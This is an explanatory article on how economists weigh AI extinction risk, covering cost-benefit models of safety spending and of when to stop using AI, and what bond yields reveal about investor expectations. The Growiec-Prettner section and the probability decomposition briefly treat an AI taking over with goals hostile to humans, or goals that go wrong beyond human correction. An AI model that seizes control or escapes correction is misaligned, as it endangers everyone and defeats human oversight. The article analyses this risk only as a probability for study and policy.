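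## Weighing extinction risk against economic gains

Economists can work out what follows from someone else's estimate of the chance of extinction without making their own. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to pay for safer roads and cleaner air, and economists have begun to apply it to AI. Their answers range from spending nothing on reducing the risk to giving up advanced AI.

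### The price of a 1 percent risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum can exceed a year's income because avoiding the risk protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 for an average American. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to 6 to 12 percent of income a year.

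For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion, about a year's GDP. A ten-year pay cut of 10 percent for every American worker would cost about $20 trillion. An economist who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent should therefore rank that risk above such a pay cut, even if the pay cut is certain.

Jones points to Covid-19 as a precedent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people who caught it. Jones makes the comparison cautiously, because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount. Covid also killed mostly old people, who had fewer years left to live.

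### What the spending would buy

How much to spend to reduce a risk depends on how well the spending works, as well as on what people would pay to eliminate it. In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

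| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The recommended spending to reduce the risk averages 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the simulations it is at least 1 percent of GDP (more than $310 billion a year; Gilson, 2026), and in 33 percent it is zero.

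These figures appear too high. In the baseline case, ten years of spending costs each person about $134,000 (0.158 × $85,000 × 10). That spending lowers the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include all ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

With all ten years of cost included, optimal spending under the same equation is zero at a 1 percent risk, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. It rises to 8.3 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. An economist who accepts those estimates would therefore have a case for very large spending.

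Smaller programs are much easier to justify. If the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, a $1 billion program pays for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline rules out such programs because it assumes that even the first dollar does little to reduce the risk. That may be too pessimistic. The world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, so researchers have probably not tried every cheap precaution.

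Nobody has measured how well any of this spending works. Safety research might fail, or it might make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Competition between developers is another obstacle. Jones suggested two measures to Gilson: a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons. However, he thought AI might be harder to contain than nuclear weapons because many more people could have access to it.

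### When to stop using AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use a dangerous AI that makes people richer. He assumes that each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that people can stop at any time and keep their gains.

Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Using AI for one more year adds 10 percent to consumption but puts a 1 percent chance on losing life itself, which is worth v times consumption. The risk is worth taking as long as 1 percent × v is less than 10 percent, so society should stop when

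v = g ÷ δ = 10 ÷ 1 = 10,

where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With consumption today set at c = 1, the results are:

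| Risk aversion | v at consumption c | Consumption when AI stops | Years of use | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 67% |
| γ = 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 96% |
| γ = 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 98% |

At γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society then accepts a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Well-being is 6 today and would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, but it could never reach 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore add at most 1, compared with the 6 that people would lose by dying.

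At a yearly risk of 2 percent, society should stop when v reaches 5. It is already 6, so under the model society should never start, at any of these levels of risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, society should use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent, and Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Risk aversion is easier to estimate. Most studies put it above 1, but they are based on choices people make at ordinary incomes, so they provide little evidence about how much a 55-fold increase would be worth.

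Poorer people have more reason to risk extinction for economic gains. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5, and would accept even the 2 percent risk for a time. A single decision for the whole world would therefore take more risk than some people want and less than others would accept.

### When AI lengthens lives

Jones then considers a one-time gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. With γ = 2, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9 percent. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the limit would rise only to 7.1 percent.

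If AI also brings medical progress that halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years and the limit on acceptable extinction risk rises to 29 percent. At γ = 3, the limit rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. The increase is so large because extra consumption adds less to well-being as people get richer, while an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year that extinction would take away.

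Most of the jump comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so later years count for less. A life with a 1 percent yearly chance of death is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 of today's years, and one with a 0.5 percent chance is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) = 67. A 25 percent chance of immediate death reduces the 67 to 50, making the two lives equally good. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29 percent.

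The strongest economic argument for accepting a substantial risk is that AI could save lives through better medicine, but it assumes that people must choose between AI now and no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until AI is safer. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and launching in ten years carries 5 percent. During the wait, about 5 percent of the population would die whom better medicine would have saved. Adding the remaining 5 percent extinction risk brings the expected loss to about 10 percent of the population, half the expected loss from launching today.

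### Adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason for waiting: people learn about dangers over time. Their model covers harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks more than extinction. Nobody knows at first whether the technology will turn out to be disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster happens, some industries can't go back to the old technology. They conclude that society should adopt the new technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage.

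The planner in the model is cautious because adoption may be irreversible, which gives waiting value even though the planner cares only about average results. In Jones's models, caution depends on risk aversion.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each of those is one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the last industry should adopt it after about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, that industry should wait almost 60 years.

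In the model, people should wait longer for a better technology because more capable AI also does more damage when someone misuses it. Faster growth therefore makes a disaster worse. Much of this effect comes from the assumption that the damage grows forever. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4 percent a year. At that rate, a permanent harm that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent counts as $71 today (1 ÷ 0.014), while one that grows by 3.8 percent counts as $500 (1 ÷ 0.002). If people found ways to limit the damage after a few decades, the case for waiting so long would be much weaker.

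The model also assumes that people learn just as fast when few industries use AI as when all of them do. That is reasonable for harms that show up in small trials, such as AI tutoring that leaves students knowing less, but less plausible for harms that appear only when AI is widespread or much more capable, because years without visible harm would provide little reassurance. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Joshua Gans similarly argues that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it or are already very worried.

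Companies have reason to adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use most heavily in the industries where it could do the most harm to outsiders. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, they could ban AI from the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen far enough.

### The strictest answer

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that almost no risk of extinction is acceptable. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with an AI takeover that raises growth to 30 percent if the AI's goals match human interests and kills everyone immediately if they don't. With a discount rate of 3 percent and risk aversion of 1.5, the takeover is worth the risk only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent. With risk aversion of 1, the limit is 45 percent.

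The 0.28 percent limit depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner value life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. In their formula, well-being at that level is so close to its ceiling that growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in *The A.I. Dilemma*. With the lower figure, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16 percent.

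Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. With a risk aversion of 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Growth of 30 percent a year would make this sacrifice less extreme, because consumption would return to its earlier level within eight years. The result is weak support for Growiec and Prettner's claim that current spending on safety is far too low, because the payment would come from the enormous incomes of a future economy and the calculation assumes that paying removes the risk completely.

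### Where the probability comes from

None of these models estimates the chance of extinction, and people disagree about it too widely for any economic method to settle the question. Growiec and Prettner list guesses from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

They do show how such a figure breaks down into parts. Extinction requires AI that can do all valuable work better than people (with probability p₁), a takeover by it (p₂), and goals that either conflict with human interests from the start (p₃) or go wrong later without anyone being able to correct them (p₄). The total is

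p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. If each is 30 percent, the total is 4.6 percent, and if each is 10 percent, it is 0.2 percent. Two economists who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach totals that differ a hundredfold.

Cost-benefit analysis can't supply the probability of extinction, but it does limit how an economist can dismiss the risk. An economist who values each life at $10 million and ranks extinction below the certain $20 trillion pay cut has to believe that the chance of extinction is under about 1 in 170. One who opposes spending anything to reduce the risk has to believe that the money would achieve almost nothing. Saying that the probability is very uncertain is not enough, because the average of an uncertain estimate can still be well above the 1 in 170 threshold.

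### Small risks and shared deaths

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks. If workers demand an extra $1,000 for a job with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that implies a value of $10 million. Critics object that these choices don't show how people value avoiding certain death, and that nobody on an ordinary income could pay $10 million to avoid it.

The objection matters more for large probabilities than for small ones. Under the formula 7 − 1/c, a person would give up 5.7 percent of consumption for life to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate death, close to the 6 percent that simple multiplication gives. To avoid a 50 percent chance, the person would give up 75 percent, but multiplication gives an impossible 300 percent. The standard figure is a reasonable guide for an economist who puts the risk at 1 percent or less, but it exaggerates what people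 would pay if they thought extinction was likely.

A harder problem is how to value the loss of everyone at once. In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, because if only 10 percent died, the survivors could have children and rebuild. Growiec and Prettner agree that people may accept more risk to their own lives than to the whole species. If so, the standard value of life understates the harm of extinction.

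### Future generations

Most of Jones's calculations count only people who are already alive. Adding a single future generation of the same size nearly doubles the recommended spending in the baseline case, from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Even if both figures are too high, the recommendation depends heavily on whether people who don't exist yet should count, which is more an ethical question than an economic one.

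If they do count, the discount rate determines how much. A life a century from now counts for 5 percent of a life today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and 37 percent at a rate of 1 percent. Without discounting, extinction could destroy an unlimited number of equally valuable years, so if well-being has a ceiling, no increase in consumption would justify any risk of extinction.

Longer lives can also reverse this argument. Jones imagines a world that will last 10,000 years, with a million births a year. The population is 100 million if life expectancy is 100, and 200 million if it is 200. If every life counts equally, a certain population of 100 million is about as good as an even chance of 200 million or none, so doubling life expectancy is worth almost any extinction risk below 50 percent.

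Here, too, the conclusion depends on assuming that the only choice is between developing AI now and never developing it. If this world delayed AI by 50 years, it would lose only about a quarter of 1 percent of all the years its people could ever live. Waiting would be better if it lowered the risk of extinction by even half a percentage point.

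## What asset prices say about extreme outcomes

Cost-benefit analysis needs an outside estimate of the chance of extinction. One possible source is the bond market, where people who misjudge the future lose money. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction soon.

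People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to. Either expectation makes people want to lend less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them, while extinction makes shares worthless.

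### The interest-rate formula

In its simplest form, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γ × g + δ,

where ρ is impatience (how much less people value something because it comes a year later), γ is risk aversion, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 1, people who will be 2 percent richer next year value an extra dollar then about 2 percent less. They will lend only if they get 2 percent more back, on top of what their impatience requires.

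With impatience of 1 percent and risk aversion of 1, the formula gives:

| What investors expect | Sum | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2 percent | 1 + 2 + 0 | 3% |
| Growth of 20 percent | 1 + 20 + 0 | 21% |
| Growth of 2 percent and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5% |

The rate on a long loan is roughly the average of the yearly rates. If investors expect 2 percent growth for 20 years and then 20 percent growth for ten, a 30-year loan should pay about 9 percent a year, while a ten-year loan still pays 3 percent. In their essay, Chow and colleagues therefore looked at 30- to 50-year rates, which were low. They reasoned that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

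### The historical test

In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the three economists checked whether growth and real interest rates have moved together in the past. They preferred to measure real rates with inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, because their yields are real rates. They compared these rates with professional forecasters' predictions of growth over ten years. For a larger sample, they also subtracted inflation forecasts from the rates on ordinary bonds, using survey data from 89 countries.

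Real interest rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. For inflation-linked bonds, when expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were about 0.6 points higher. When the economists compared changes in the two over time, the corresponding average was 0.53 points. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

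If the real rate rises 0.53 points for each point of expected growth, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 20 percent would add about 9.5 points to the real rate, instead of the 18 points in the table. An increase that large would be obvious, but the historical data contain nothing like it. The economists even excluded as outliers any cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

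The evidence on extinction is less direct, because it mostly concerns people's own chances of dying. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not live to see, but neither shows how a shared danger would affect a country's interest rates.

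### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether bond investors respond to AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how the yields on US government bonds (the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price) changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds.

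To see how easily chance could produce such a fall, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, random dates matched the change in 10- to 20-year Treasury yields less than 1 percent of the time. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the figure was 3.9 percent for the shorter window and 13.2 percent for the longer one. The evidence is therefore weaker for a lasting effect than for a fall around the release.

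Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, the formula implies that impressive models made investors expect less growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an end to scarcity. At a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the totals would be 1.47 or 2.93 points. The second total is hard to believe, because investors would have had to put the yearly chance of an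 extreme outcome at 2.93 percent or more in November 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron doubt that falling yields must reflect lower growth expectations. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. However, the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases.

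Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rose around releases of open-weight models and fell only around releases of closed ones. One possible reason is that the benefits of open models spread more widely, which would matter if bond buyers care about their own share of the gains.

### Real rates in late 2026

The ten-year American real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Robertson reported in August, in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026), that real borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade.

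The December figure is almost exactly what the formula gives for ordinary growth, but the match is partly coincidence. If people are impatient, the formula can't give a negative real rate for a growing economy, yet the British ten-year real rate was −0.2 percent at the end of 2022. Aging populations and other factors can keep rates well below what the formula gives.

If AI explained the whole American increase of 1.3 points, investors would have raised their forecasts of yearly growth by about 1.3 points using the formula, or 2.5 points using the historical relationship. That would be a large change, but far short of explosive growth. If fear of extinction explained the whole increase, investors would see an added extinction risk of 1.3 percent a year, or about 12 percent over a decade.

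Rising yields may have more ordinary explanations. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thought they might reflect an expected productivity boom from AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely reacted when AI shares fell sharply in early November. But that evidence covers only one week, when investors were more worried about regulation and permits for data centers than about AI's long-run potential.

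The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that expectations of higher short-term rates explained much of the rise in Treasury yields in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). This doesn't rule out growth expectations as a cause, because investors might expect higher short-term rates because they expect faster growth.

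### Why ordinary rates can hide extreme expectations

Investors may not have thought much about transformative AI. Their reaction to model releases suggests they aren't ignoring it entirely, but it doesn't show that they have worked out what such AI would do to the economy. If they are wrong about growth, someone who knows better can profit. At a real rate of 3 percent, a bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $74. A trader can borrow the bond, sell it, and buy it back for $39 if the rate then jumps to 10 percent. Enough trades of this kind would push the rate up before the growth arrived.

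Few people can profit from being right about extinction. A trader who expects it makes money only if other investors come to fear it while there is still time to spend the winnings. Otherwise the trader can benefit only by borrowing and spending early, and lenders limit how much anyone can borrow without collateral. A well-informed minority could therefore be very worried without affecting interest rates much.

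Another objection is that AI's gains may go to a few owners. The formula uses the growth of bond buyers' own consumption, which can differ from the growth of the economy. If buyers expect AI to take their wages and reduce their consumption by 1 percent a year, the formula gives a rate of 1 − 1 = 0, however fast total output grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes such a model, by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

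*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite result with an earlier model. In that model, each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, and competition to own more raises interest rates beforehand. So even the direction of the effect depends on how people expect to get a share of AI's output.

People may also want insurance against losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this demand in the stock market. (Chen works at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from a short outline.) In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, leaving it 25 percent poorer. AI companies' dividends grow when this happens, so households buy the shares as partial insurance. If such an advance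 has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

Chen doesn't calculate interest rates, but the same numbers can be used to estimate the effect on a safe one-year bond. At Chen's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption (1 ÷ 0.75⁴). A 1 percent chance of this loss makes the bond worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3.2 = 1.022 times as much as it would be otherwise, which lowers its yield by about two percentage points. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise the yield by about the same amount, so investors could fear both outcomes and still accept an ordinary interest rate.

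Growth might also have little effect on interest rates if it consists of new products. Chow and colleagues acknowledge Philip Trammell's argument that a steady supply of new products could keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people became. People would then have no reason to save less. A risk of extinction would still raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

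### How much skepticism the rates justify

A real rate of 2.9 percent is good evidence that investors as a group are not confident that explosive growth will come within ten years and that they will share in it. Growth of 20 percent would imply a real rate of 21 percent under the formula and about 12 percent under the historical relationship. The much lower actual rate gives some support to economists who treat explosive growth as a remote possibility. But if investors take their growth forecasts from economists, their agreement is not independent evidence. A ten-year rate also shows little about what investors expect after 2036.

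The evidence against a moderate chance of extreme growth is much weaker. If investors saw a 10 percent chance of 20 percent annual growth over the next decade and otherwise expected 2 percent, the ten-year interest rate would be about 3.9 percent, compared with 3 percent if they were certain of 2 percent growth. Weighting the rates for the two outcomes, 21 and 3 percent, by their probabilities gives 4.8 percent, but the actual rate would be lower because bond buyers care most about the ordinary future, in which they would need the money more. The 0.9-point difference between 3 and 3.9 percent is smaller than the increase in rates since 2022, which deficits alone might explain.

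Interest rates are even weaker evidence about extinction. A 10 percent chance of extinction over 30 years would add only 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year rate. In the earlier cost-benefit comparison, a 1 in 170 chance was enough for extinction to outrank the ten-year pay cut. That chance, spread over ten years, would add 0.06 points. Between November 6 and 16, 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by almost five times as much, from 2.63 to 2.92 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).
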